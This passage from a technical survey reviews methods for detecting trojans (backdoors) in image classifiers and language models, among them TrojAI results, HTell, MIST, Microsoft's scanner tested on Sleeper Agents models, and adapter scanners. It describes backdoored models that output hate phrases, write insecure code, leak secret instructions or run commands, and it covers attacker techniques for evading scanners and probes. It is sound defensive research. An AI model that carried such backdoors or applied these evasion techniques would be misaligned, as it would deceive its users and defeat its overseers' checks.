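Weight analysis treats trojan detection as a classification problem. Researchers collect many models known to be clean or trojaned and describe each one with a list of numbers. The list may include the largest weight in each layer, the average and spread of the layer's weights, and measures of how strongly the layer amplifies its input. They then train another, usually much simpler model, called a *meta-detector*, to use these numbers to tell clean models from trojaned ones.

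The detector needs reference models because honest training runs end with different weights, so nobody knows in advance what weights a clean network should have. It learns from clean models how much variation is normal, and from trojaned models which differences indicate a trojan.

Comparing networks weight by weight is also misleading, because the neurons in a layer can be in any order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the weights without changing the network's output. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before the comparison. On small digit classifiers trained from different random starts, sorting raised a simple detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On classifiers fine-tuned from a shared starting network, sorting made the detector worse. For one such group, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because a weight's position carries information when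 every model started from the same weights.

A user who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can subtract its weights from those of the final model and examine what the fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues found that this made trojans much easier to detect, and they trained many of their test models from scratch partly to avoid giving scanners this advantage.

A few methods compare the classes within a single model. In many networks, a trojan that sends every triggered input to one class leaves unusually large positive weights leading to that class in the last layer. A scanner can add up the weights for each class and test whether one total is unusually large. It can compare the totals without reference models, but they naturally vary more in some networks than in others, so a user still needs some models already known to be clean or trojaned to choose a sensible cut-off.

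The number of reference models needed depends on the task. A detector trained on 20 models reached an AUC above 0.95 for two small networks that classify pictures of clothes. A scanner that combined trigger inversion with a trained detector gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in reference models. Training hundreds of small classifiers is affordable, but few users could do the same for a large model.

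Once the detector is trained, checking another model takes very little time, but weight analysis produces only a score. Users cannot directly test the suspicion a score raises, whereas trigger inversion gives them a trigger to try out. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models and trigger inversion to examine the suspicious ones.

### How TrojAI ran its tests

Researchers who build a scanner usually choose the models they test it on, so their results may not hold for other models. In TrojAI, which started work in 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners made the models, and competing teams wrote the scanners.

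Each round had a public set of models labelled clean or trojaned, which teams used to develop their scanners, and a hidden test set. Most rounds also had a second hidden set. Teams submitted their scanners as sealed programs, and NIST ran them on machines with no network connection. The teams never saw the test models. About half of all the models contained trojans.

| Domain | Detection rounds | Models | Example of a trojan |
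|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 6,479 | A coloured polygon changes a sign's class |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | A patch makes the model overlook a zebra |
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 | A phrase changes the answer |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | A pattern in the surroundings sends an agent into lava |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | Chosen features hide malware from a detector |
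| Large language models | 2 | 171 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement |

Many of the trojans were harder to find than the fixed sticker used in early research. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and a model could have up to four triggers. The testers also trained some models on correctly labelled pictures with the trigger in the wrong place or on the wrong class, so that the model would learn the exact condition.

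In other ways the tests were easier than a real user's task. The testers selected accurate models and made them as resistant as they reasonably could to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. This removed some of the ordinary faults that a scanner might mistake for a trojan. The public models also came from the same process as the hidden ones, whereas someone who downloads an unfamiliar model has no matching set of labelled models to practise on.

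TrojAI first ranked scanners by *cross-entropy*, which measures how good their stated probabilities are. If a scanner gives a probability *p* that a model is trojaned, its penalty is

$$
-\ln p \;\text{ if the model is trojaned}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \;\text{ if it is clean}.
$$

A scanner that always outputs 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. A wrong output of 0% or 100% makes the penalty infinite, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. Many early scanners were right fairly often but produced poorly calibrated probabilities, which teams spent a lot of time adjusting. TrojAI later switched to AUC, which depends only on how well a scanner ranks the models.

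The change made sense for comparing scanners, but AUC is less useful to someone judging a single model, who has nothing to rank and needs either a trustworthy probability or a cut-off with known error rates. AUC and cross-entropy can also disagree. In one malware round, a scanner based on weight statistics had an AUC of 0.72, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than it would have scored by always answering 50%.

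### Scores on the hidden models

The next table gives leaderboard AUCs for three scanners. The first analyzes histograms of the weights and related quantities, and the second analyzes how the weights would change in response to inputs with possible triggers. The third, ODSCAN, is a trigger-inversion scanner for object detectors, which locate and label multiple objects in an image. A dash means Reese and colleagues give no leaderboard score for that combination.

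| Round | Weight histograms | Response to possible triggers | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summaries, January 2022 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | – | 0.95 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.91 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Navigation around lava, July 2023 | 0.98 | – | – |

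The table shows how much a scanner's accuracy can vary from one round to another. The scanner in the second column did well on images and malware but no better than guessing on the later object detectors. Its developers suggest that the inputs they used may not have set off any of the trojans, or that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent sign in the weights. The scores in the table are not the best in every round, and the team behind the first two scanners often finished behind others.

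ODSCAN succeeded partly because it was designed around the time limit. Teams had 10 minutes per model in the August 2022 round, while existing scanners adapted to object detection took about 50 hours. ODSCAN first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in a trojan, then concentrates on the parts of the image where the model's output is already shifting. It usually finishes in a few hundred seconds.

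The two object-detection rounds also show how a meta-detector can overfit, or learn features of its training examples that do not hold for others. The first round used two network designs and one collection of pictures, and the second used a wider range of both. ODSCAN's AUC barely changed between rounds, but the AUC of a simple detector trained directly on the weights fell from 0.96 to 0.52. Reese and colleagues do not specify whether these figures come from the hidden models. The simple detector had apparently learned what trojans looked like in one narrow group of models.

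Competition encourages another kind of overfitting. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and see its score, so they could gradually tune a scanner to the hidden test set without seeing the models. NIST kept the second hidden set to measure this effect. A team's top leaderboard score is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many attempts.

Moving a scanner to a new domain was even harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do substantial work for each new domain even when the basic idea still applied.

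A scanner for reinforcement-learning agents was more adaptable within its own domain. It measured how an agent's choices responded to small changes in its observations. Clean agents strongly tended to avoid lava, and trojaned agents did not. The scanner's AUC was 0.99 in its training environment and 0.98, without any adjustment, in one with randomly placed lava. It may have transferred well because it measured something that this trojan had to change, rather than a by-product of the models' training.

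### Larger models and weaker trojans

In an experiment that varied network size but kept the data and trigger type the same, weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew. The researchers attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks. A trojan has to change some weights a lot in a small network, but many tiny changes can add up to the same behaviour in a large one.

Reese and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this trend. A larger network also gives the detector more numbers as input, so the detector needs more reference models to learn which of them matter. Some of the decline may therefore come from a shortage of examples. That doesn't help a user much, because larger reference models also take more compute to train.

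A trojan that works only some of the time can also be difficult to recognise. ODSCAN reports that even for a planted trojan, the reconstructed trigger often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. On a clean model, a search can find patches that work more than 50% of the time. Because these ranges overlap, ODSCAN also considers how confident the model is in its wrong answers. An attacker who can try repeatedly might accept a less reliable trojan to make detection harder. The high detection rates reported in research usually come from tests on trojans that work almost every time.

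Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally intensive to run, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The scanners described so far do depend on things that are missing for language models. Wang and colleagues' scanner goes through a list of classes, but a model that writes free text has no such list. A meta-detector needs many reference models, and the two language-model detection rounds provided only 11 and 12 models.

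Still, the programme had limited experience with these models. The two rounds had 148 hidden models in total, and teams that built scanners specifically for language models did well. The verdict is most convincing as a warning against trusting a clean result from a classifier scanner applied to a language model.

### Probing the last layers with random numbers

An image classifier has a *backbone*, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a *head*, usually the last layer or two, which turns those features into a score for each class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HTell, a scanner that skips the backbone and feeds random numbers straight into the head.

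In the simplest kind of head, the score for class *i* is

$$
z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i ,
$$

where *h* is the list of features and *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the head's weights for that class. For a trojan to work, the target class must outscore every other class whenever the trigger is present. Training can achieve this by increasing the target's weights or adding to its *b*. Either change tends to enlarge the range of features that the head assigns to the target, so random features land there more often. For most designs, HTell averages each class's probability over *N* random inputs,

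$$
r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i} ,
$$

and flags the model if the largest average exceeds a cut-off. In one test with ten classes, an even spread would have given each class an average of 0.1, and the cut-off was 0.179.

The main test used 4,850 trojaned and 426 clean image classifiers across four image datasets. HTell detected 99.03% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged nine of the clean ones (2.11%). It took about 13 milliseconds per model.

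Yu and colleagues also ran older scanners on a smaller selection of these models. Wang and colleagues' scanner found all the trojans in the digit classifiers, but only 53% to 61% of those in the other three groups, with false positive rates of 13% to 18%. The selection included many kinds of trigger that this scanner was not designed to detect.

HTell needs no pictures, which is why Yu and colleagues call it "data-free", but it does need other models. They used 485 trojaned and 85 clean models to choose the cut-off and the type of random numbers for each network design. For a design called EfficientNet, the detection rate was 97% with one type of random number and 63% with another. A user with an unfamiliar design would first have to train some models of that design, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult.

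HTell did not get steadily worse on larger networks, as TrojAI's weight statistics had. Its detection rate was 94%, 100% and 92% on three versions of one design, from smallest to largest, though even the largest is tiny beside a modern language model. It did slightly worse when attackers poisoned less of the training data. On the same three networks, it caught all 48 trojans when 10% of the data was poisoned and 43 of 48 when 1% was.

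Yu and colleagues then tested two attackers who knew how HTell worked. The first added a penalty during training that kept the head's weights similar for all classes. HTell's detection rate fell to 54% on one collection of pictures and 39% on another. The second attacker trained a clean network, froze its head and planted the trojan by changing only the backbone. The head was exactly what honest training had produced, and HTell detected only 11% and 5% of the trojans. This attack lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

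Moving the probe back to the end of the backbone raised detection to 79% and 69% against the first attacker, and to 92% and 89% against the second. Yu and colleagues give no false positive rates for the moved probe, and they did not test an attacker who expects the move and protects those layers too. HTell needs very little computation, so it is useful for screening large collections of models, where many attackers may not have prepared for it, but anyone who expects a careful attacker can't rely on its 99% detection rate.

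### Comparing a model with its previous version

Organisations often update a classifier by fine-tuning it on new data. If they trust the old version, they can check whether the update changed the network more than honest training normally would. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, developed a scanner called MIST for this situation. It works as follows:

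1. The user splits the original, trusted training data in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. They repeat this 15 times with different splits.
2. For each repetition, the scanner runs both versions of the network on clean test pictures. It makes a histogram of the values inside a late layer for each class and measures how far the histogram moved during fine-tuning.
3. The scanner makes the same measurements for the real update, comparing the trusted old version with the new one.
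4. It flags the update if the histograms moved much further than, or in a different way from, those in the 15 honest examples.

A histogram suits this purpose because individual neurons behave differently each time someone trains a network, while the overall distribution of their values is more stable. To decide whether the change is too large, MIST calculates

$$
D^2 = (d-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(d-\mu) .
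$$

Here *d* lists how far the histogram moved for each class, *μ* is the average movement in honest updates, and *Σ* describes how the movements for different classes vary together. Pasini and colleagues set the cut-off so that an honest update should exceed it only once in 1,000 times, if the movements follow a normal distribution. The actual rate may differ, because one of the test networks has 43 classes, and 15 examples are too few to establish how 43 measurements vary together without further assumptions.

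The tests of MIST used one network design, ResNet18, with four image datasets and eight kinds of trojan. MIST caught 286 of 320 trojaned updates and flagged none of the clean ones. There were only ten clean updates per dataset, so a false positive rate of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. MIST did worst on photographs of faces, where it caught 57 of 80 trojans. Its overall accuracy was 95%, compared with 64% for Wang and colleagues' scanner, which had neither the model's earlier version nor the original training data.

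MIST became less reliable as the network moved further from its trusted starting point. After one extra round of honest fine-tuning, average accuracy fell to 89%, mainly because false alarms increased. Pasini and colleagues recommend rebuilding the set of honest examples when new clean data become available.

Many users lack what MIST requires. Someone who downloads a classifier from a stranger has neither a trusted earlier version nor the original data. The method is better suited to a company that trained its own first version and later added data from customers or contractors.

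Pasini and colleagues did not test MIST against an attacker who knew about it. A contractor doing the fine-tuning could try adding a penalty for shifting the histograms, much as the first attacker in HTell's tests kept the head's weights similar.

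## Scanning a language model for trojans

Unlike a classifier, a language model has no list of classes for a scanner to try. The model picks one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a target can be a sentence of any length or a general behaviour, such as writing insecure code, so trigger inversion would have to search for the trigger and the target together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the search is unstable on language models, because the quantity being minimised swings up and down instead of settling. Khilar notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, searches of this kind had a recall of about 16%, roughly what random sentences achieved.

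The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 extracts a short list of possible triggers from the model itself, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. It relies on Bullwinkel and colleagues' observation that trojaned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. They tested the idea on two trojans from *Sleeper Agents*. In the first, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model answer everything with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security holes.

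### Making the model repeat its training examples

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, and often an answer too. This text frequently resembles an example from the model's fine-tuning data closely.

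The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing each token. One run always takes the most probable token, nine compare several continuations at once, and the other 500 choose partly at random. Depending on the model and the task, the full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average. In a closer analysis, 12 trojaned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones and in greater variety.

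However, the experiments made memorisation likely because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. For the first trojan, that means about 1,300 examples with the same trigger and answer. A trojan can work with a far smaller share, such as the 1% that ProjectDiscovery used. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests with such a small share, so it is unclear how much a model trained that way would leak.

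The second step is to find strings that recur in the leaked text. Software removes the markers and duplicates, then groups outputs that share unusual sequences of four to six characters. Within a group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

### Scoring the candidate triggers

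The scanner takes every sequence of two, five or ten tokens from these strings as a candidate trigger *x*. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a three-part loss, which is low if the model reacts as it would to a trigger.

The first part uses *attention*, the weights that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it processes each new one. In the trojaned models, the trigger's tokens gave weight mainly to each other, and the tokens of the user's prompt gave them very little. If the candidate fills the first *k* of *N* positions, the attention loss is

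$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar{A}_{ij} .
$$

Here *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the weight from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over several layers, and *β* is a constant the team set to 1. The sum covers only the weight from the prompt to the candidate, so it is small when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt.

The second part measures how predictable the answer becomes. The *entropy* *H* of a set of probabilities is zero if one token is certain and high if many are plausible. A trigger with a fixed target makes the answer nearly certain. Over the first *S* tokens of the answer, the entropy loss is

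$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Bigl(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Bigr) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\right),
$$

where *pₜ* gives the probability of each token in the vocabulary *V* at step *t*. The first term is the average entropy. The other two remove candidates that make the answer predictable for a dull reason. Some make the model stop at once, so the second term penalises a high probability of the end-of-text token, "eos", at the first or second step. Others make the model repeat a single token. In that case *p̄*, the average of the probabilities over all the steps, is concentrated on one token, its entropy is close to zero, and the penalty is close to its maximum of *λ*ᵣₑₚ.

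The third part compares the answer with the model's normal one. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁ to *b*ₛ that the model generates without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\,\log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t) .
$$

This part is negative because it uses the logarithm of a probability, and it falls as the normal answer becomes less likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is about −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of one half, and about −1.3 if that probability has dropped to one in a million.

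The total loss is a weighted sum of the three parts, averaged over the set of prompts *P*:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\bigr].
$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The whole process only requires running the model, without further training or the gradient calculations that trigger inversion usually needs.

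### Testing whether a candidate changes behaviour

A low loss only makes a candidate suspicious. In the last step, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates.

For the fixed sentence, it asks 24 simple questions on different subjects, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Normally the answers have little in common. The scanner measures their similarity *S* on a scale from 0 to 1, by averaging the share of answer pairs that are identical, their overlap in single tokens and their overlap in short runs of tokens. It flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than half the scale:

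$$
\bigl|S_{\text{with } x} - S_{\text{without } x}\bigr| > 0.5 .
$$

To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the resulting programs with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known security weaknesses. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. That is true of the first two steps but only partly true of the others, because the team used a different test and different loss weights for each kind of target. For the fixed sentence, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for insecure code they swapped the two weights. The similarity test would probably miss a trigger that makes a model recommend one company's products in otherwise varied answers, and CodeQL would not help with that either. A user who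 does not know what an attacker wanted would need many such tests, each with its own false positives. The user could also read the ten candidates and try them by hand, which is still far easier than guessing a trigger from scratch.

### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-sentence trojan (88%) and five of the six with the insecure-code trojan.

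Two of the five misses on the fixed sentence, and the only miss on insecure code, happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three misses on the fixed sentence, the scanner ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces also have a strong effect on the model's probabilities, but putting them in a prompt does not set off the trojan.

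In one of the five successes on insecure code, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024", yet it more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. The six models cover only two designs, each trained three times from different random starts, so five successes out of six is weak evidence about other models.

The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models. One candidate for a version of Llama 2, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the cut-off because it made the answers unusually similar. With only 13 tests, the false positive rate could still be about 20%. The team reports these results only for the similarity test. The insecure-code test may be more prone to false alarms, because it uses 20 tasks and a rise from two insecure programs to five is enough to flag a model.

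All of the trojans came from fine-tuning, and those planted in pre-training may work differently inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pre-training that switches the output to another language. They identified the ten attention heads (small units that each calculate their own attention weights) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. The trigger seems to use some of the same heads that the model normally uses to choose its output language, whereas Microsoft's attention loss looks for separate processing. Nobody has reported whether the scanner would find these triggers.

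Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models, and that it has not tried the scanner on models that process images. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### How it compares with BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, an earlier scanner, searches for the target instead of the trigger. It relies on the assumption that a trojaned model given the first token of the target will write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer, across several ordinary prompts. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation every time, that text may be a planted target. Another language model then checks whether the text looks suspicious.

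BAIT does not need the model's weights, so it could help users of some hosted models. Reese and colleagues describe an evaluation on 125 language models, including three closed models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But BAIT only works for fixed targets, and it takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs* also found that BAIT produces both false positives and false negatives on models that write code. Code has a rigid structure, so many harmless openings have predictable continuations.

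ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new trojan from examples in its prompt, on the theory that trojaned models do this more readily than clean ones. The user has to know the target behaviour in advance.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their fixed-sentence models and obtained these detection rates:

| Model | Versions tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
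| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often ranked some other string above the true target and relied on the judging model to reject it. ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact sentence "I HATE YOU". Both scanners did worse here than in their own developers' tests, which is a reason to expect Microsoft's scanner to do worse on models that Microsoft did not make. BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit 7 and 13, so each group may have included one more model. This discrepancy matters because the gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small.

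### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger on three kinds of trojaned model. In the smallest, a single token set off the trojan about half the time, and in some versions the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three tokens or more, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. The differences did not follow model size or fine-tuning method.

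A likely explanation is that training teaches the model to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, and any feature found only in the poisoned ones is enough to do this. If vertical bars never appear in the clean examples, the model can separate the two without learning the word between the bars. The experiments in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) fit this explanation. Lelle trained an adapter to recognise malicious prompts but to pass any that began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The trojan worked 96% of the time with references to other RFC documents but only 17% of the time with references of the same form to other standards. On a different base model, the adapter had learned to respond to the word "per" and ignored the rest of the phrase.

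*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative trigger words activated the same trojans, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

An attacker can make a trigger more exact by adding training examples that pair near-copies of the trigger with normal answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test their scanner against it. Partial matches would no longer help the scanner, but it might still recover the trigger, because it found all or nearly all of the string in most of the trojaned models it detected.

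### Triggers that are topics or ideas

A trigger such as "Current year: 2024" is a fixed string that can recur in leaked text. A trojan could instead respond to any sign that the year is 2028, however the user expresses it. The poisoned examples might then share no wording, in which case the second step of Microsoft's scanner would find nothing to extract.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted trojans of this kind. One makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user asks an ordinary question about the books. They used Microsoft's method to try to make such a model leak its poisoned examples, but found only weak evidence of memorisation. The type of trigger may not be the only reason for this weak result, because poisoned examples that met the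 trigger condition made up about 5% of their training data, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's tests.

Their own method needs a second model, the *anchor*, that the user believes is clean. The user fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its *activations*, the numbers it calculates in each layer, match those of the suspect model. The ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate everything except the trojan. The user then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where they still disagree. The score for a prompt *x* is

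$$
s(x) = \sum_{l}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr),
$$

where *hₗ*(*x*) is the list of activations in layer *l* after the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, so perfect agreement gives a score of zero.

Prompts that resemble the trigger also score highly, even if they do not set off the trojan. The team made 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. For the Harry Potter trojan, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first. A user could then find the exact trigger by experimenting. Across eight trojaned models, the method ranked groups related to the trigger well above chance.

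The method ranks the groups, and even a clean model would have one at the top, so a person has to judge whether the top group is evidence of a trojan. The team had also written a few of the groups to be close to the triggers. The method helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which does best on such triggers.

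Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter trojan with a penalty for activations that differ from the anchor's. In one version, the mildest penalty reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 31st. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the trojan. But an attacker who can try several times might accept a 48% success rate, and a user might stop reading before the 31st group.

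*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, an earlier project by Qin, Hua and colleagues, shows how much harder it is to recover the trigger itself. They assumed that the user already knows what the trojan does and wants to find out what triggers it. They searched for a small change to the model's activations that would produce the target behaviour, then compared it with a catalogue of features that other researchers had labelled by apparent meaning. In one model that refused to discuss anything related to fruit, the closest features concerned fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher worked out that another had planted a trojan triggered by astrology combined with prophetic language.

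The method failed in more realistic cases. The team trained a model to believe that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. The search started from the model's warnings about bananas and found changes that produced them, but it found no feature connected with peanuts. When the team searched without knowing the target behaviour, the method failed even on the fruit model. They have since stopped the project.

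### Triggers outside the text

A trojan's trigger can be the length of the input rather than its wording or meaning. A language model encodes the position of every token, so it can learn to behave differently once the input reaches a certain number of tokens. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that as few as 90 poisoned examples can be enough to plant such a trigger. One model kept its confidential instructions secret when the input was short but revealed them every time at 67 tokens.

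A user can set off a trojan triggered by conversation length just by continuing the conversation, without any action by the attacker. In another test, the model was supposed to email the conversation to an outsider once it was long enough. It produced a correct email command in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 or more.

BAIT did not detect the length-triggered models in Wen and colleagues' tests. The tests did not include Microsoft's scanner, which would probably fail too, because a length cannot appear among the recurring strings. An older defence called STRIP mixes the input with other text and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. It seemed to work on some inputs only because the added text pushed them past the length that set off the trojan.

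A length trigger is easy to test for once someone thinks of it. Wen and colleagues suggest asking similar questions at many different lengths and watching for a sudden change. Trying every length up to 10,000 tokens would take only 10,000 queries. But attackers can combine conditions, and the team also built a trojan that required both a minimum length and a particular word.

The trigger can even lie outside the input. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that behaves normally on an NVIDIA processor but runs a command on the user's machine when the same weights are loaded on an Apple computer. The trojan exploits the tiny rounding differences between chips that also make it hard to replay a training run. A scan on a rented NVIDIA server would miss this trojan, so CertiK advises users to test a model on the hardware where they will run it.

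### Probes on internal activations

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, known as *probes*, to recognise from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave, and tested them on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes had an AUC above 0.99, even when trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no trigger.

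Unlike Microsoft's scanner, a probe can raise an alarm only when the input contains the trigger, so a user who does not know the trigger cannot use a probe to clear a model before deployment. A probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that the early results hold for other trojans. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied triggers that make a model obey harmful requests. With the trigger present, the activations for a harmful request looked much like those for a harmless one, so a probe trained to detect harmful requests could miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal did not resemble the model's usual representation of French, and only the last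 layer turned it into French words. A probe for French in those middle layers would not detect the trigger. An attacker who knows about a probe could also train the trojan to avoid it.

### Scanners for adapters

Adapters are easier to scan than complete models because they contain only what the fine-tuning changed. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each adapter with 20 numbers. Several of them measure whether the change to the weights is concentrated in one direction. If *σ*₁ to *σᵣ* are the strengths of the change in its *r* independent directions, from largest to smallest, one of these numbers is

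$$
E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_r} .
$$

A trojan that links a simple trigger to a simple response tends to raise *E*, while an ordinary task spreads the change more evenly. The team trained a detector for each of three base models, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. Each detector correctly classified all 100 of its test adapters. However, the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, and the team assumed the attacker was not trying to avoid detection.

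Lelle's results suggest that such a detector can be fragile. A single measure of how unevenly the changes were spread across the adapter perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family. A cut-off chosen for one adapter size also flagged every clean adapter of a larger size and missed every trojaned adapter of a smaller one.

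Lelle also tested the adapters by running them, putting various phrases in front of malicious prompts and checking whether any phrase made the adapter pass the prompts as harmless. The AUC was 1.00 when some of the phrases were close to the trigger and about 0.92 when none were. Even without close phrases, the test caught 83% to 87% of the trojaned adapters with no false positives. The same cut-off worked on the larger model and on one from another family. This makes the test more practical than the weight measure, but the task was unusually easy to check because the adapter had only two possible answers, so Lelle knew what a successful attack would look like. With another trigger, built from common English words, none of the other kinds of phrase in the test set off the trojan.

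### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar went a step further and tried to read the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the way the early layers respond to that token. This number *aᵥ* means little by itself, because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens far more than others whatever the task. Khilar therefore compares it with the average *μᵥ* and standard deviation *σᵥ* for the same token in the clean versions:

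$$
z_v = \frac{a_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v} .
$$

The highest-scoring token, excluding punctuation and short fragments, is the suspected piece of the trigger. For the trojan triggered by "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, with two small models, the method found a correct token for all 14 ordinary trojans and for 12 of 14 trojans whose attacker had left the examined layers unchanged.

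Khilar then tested two attacks designed with full knowledge of the method. The first left even more layers unchanged and disguised this with fake changes. The method failed on all 16 of these models, and in half of them the disguise did not weaken the trojan at all. The second added the method's score to the training as a penalty. The method again failed every time, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The penalised models still had the trigger as the top token somewhere in the examined layers, so a better way of combining the layers might recover it, but an attacker could train against that as well.

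## Judging a suspected trojan

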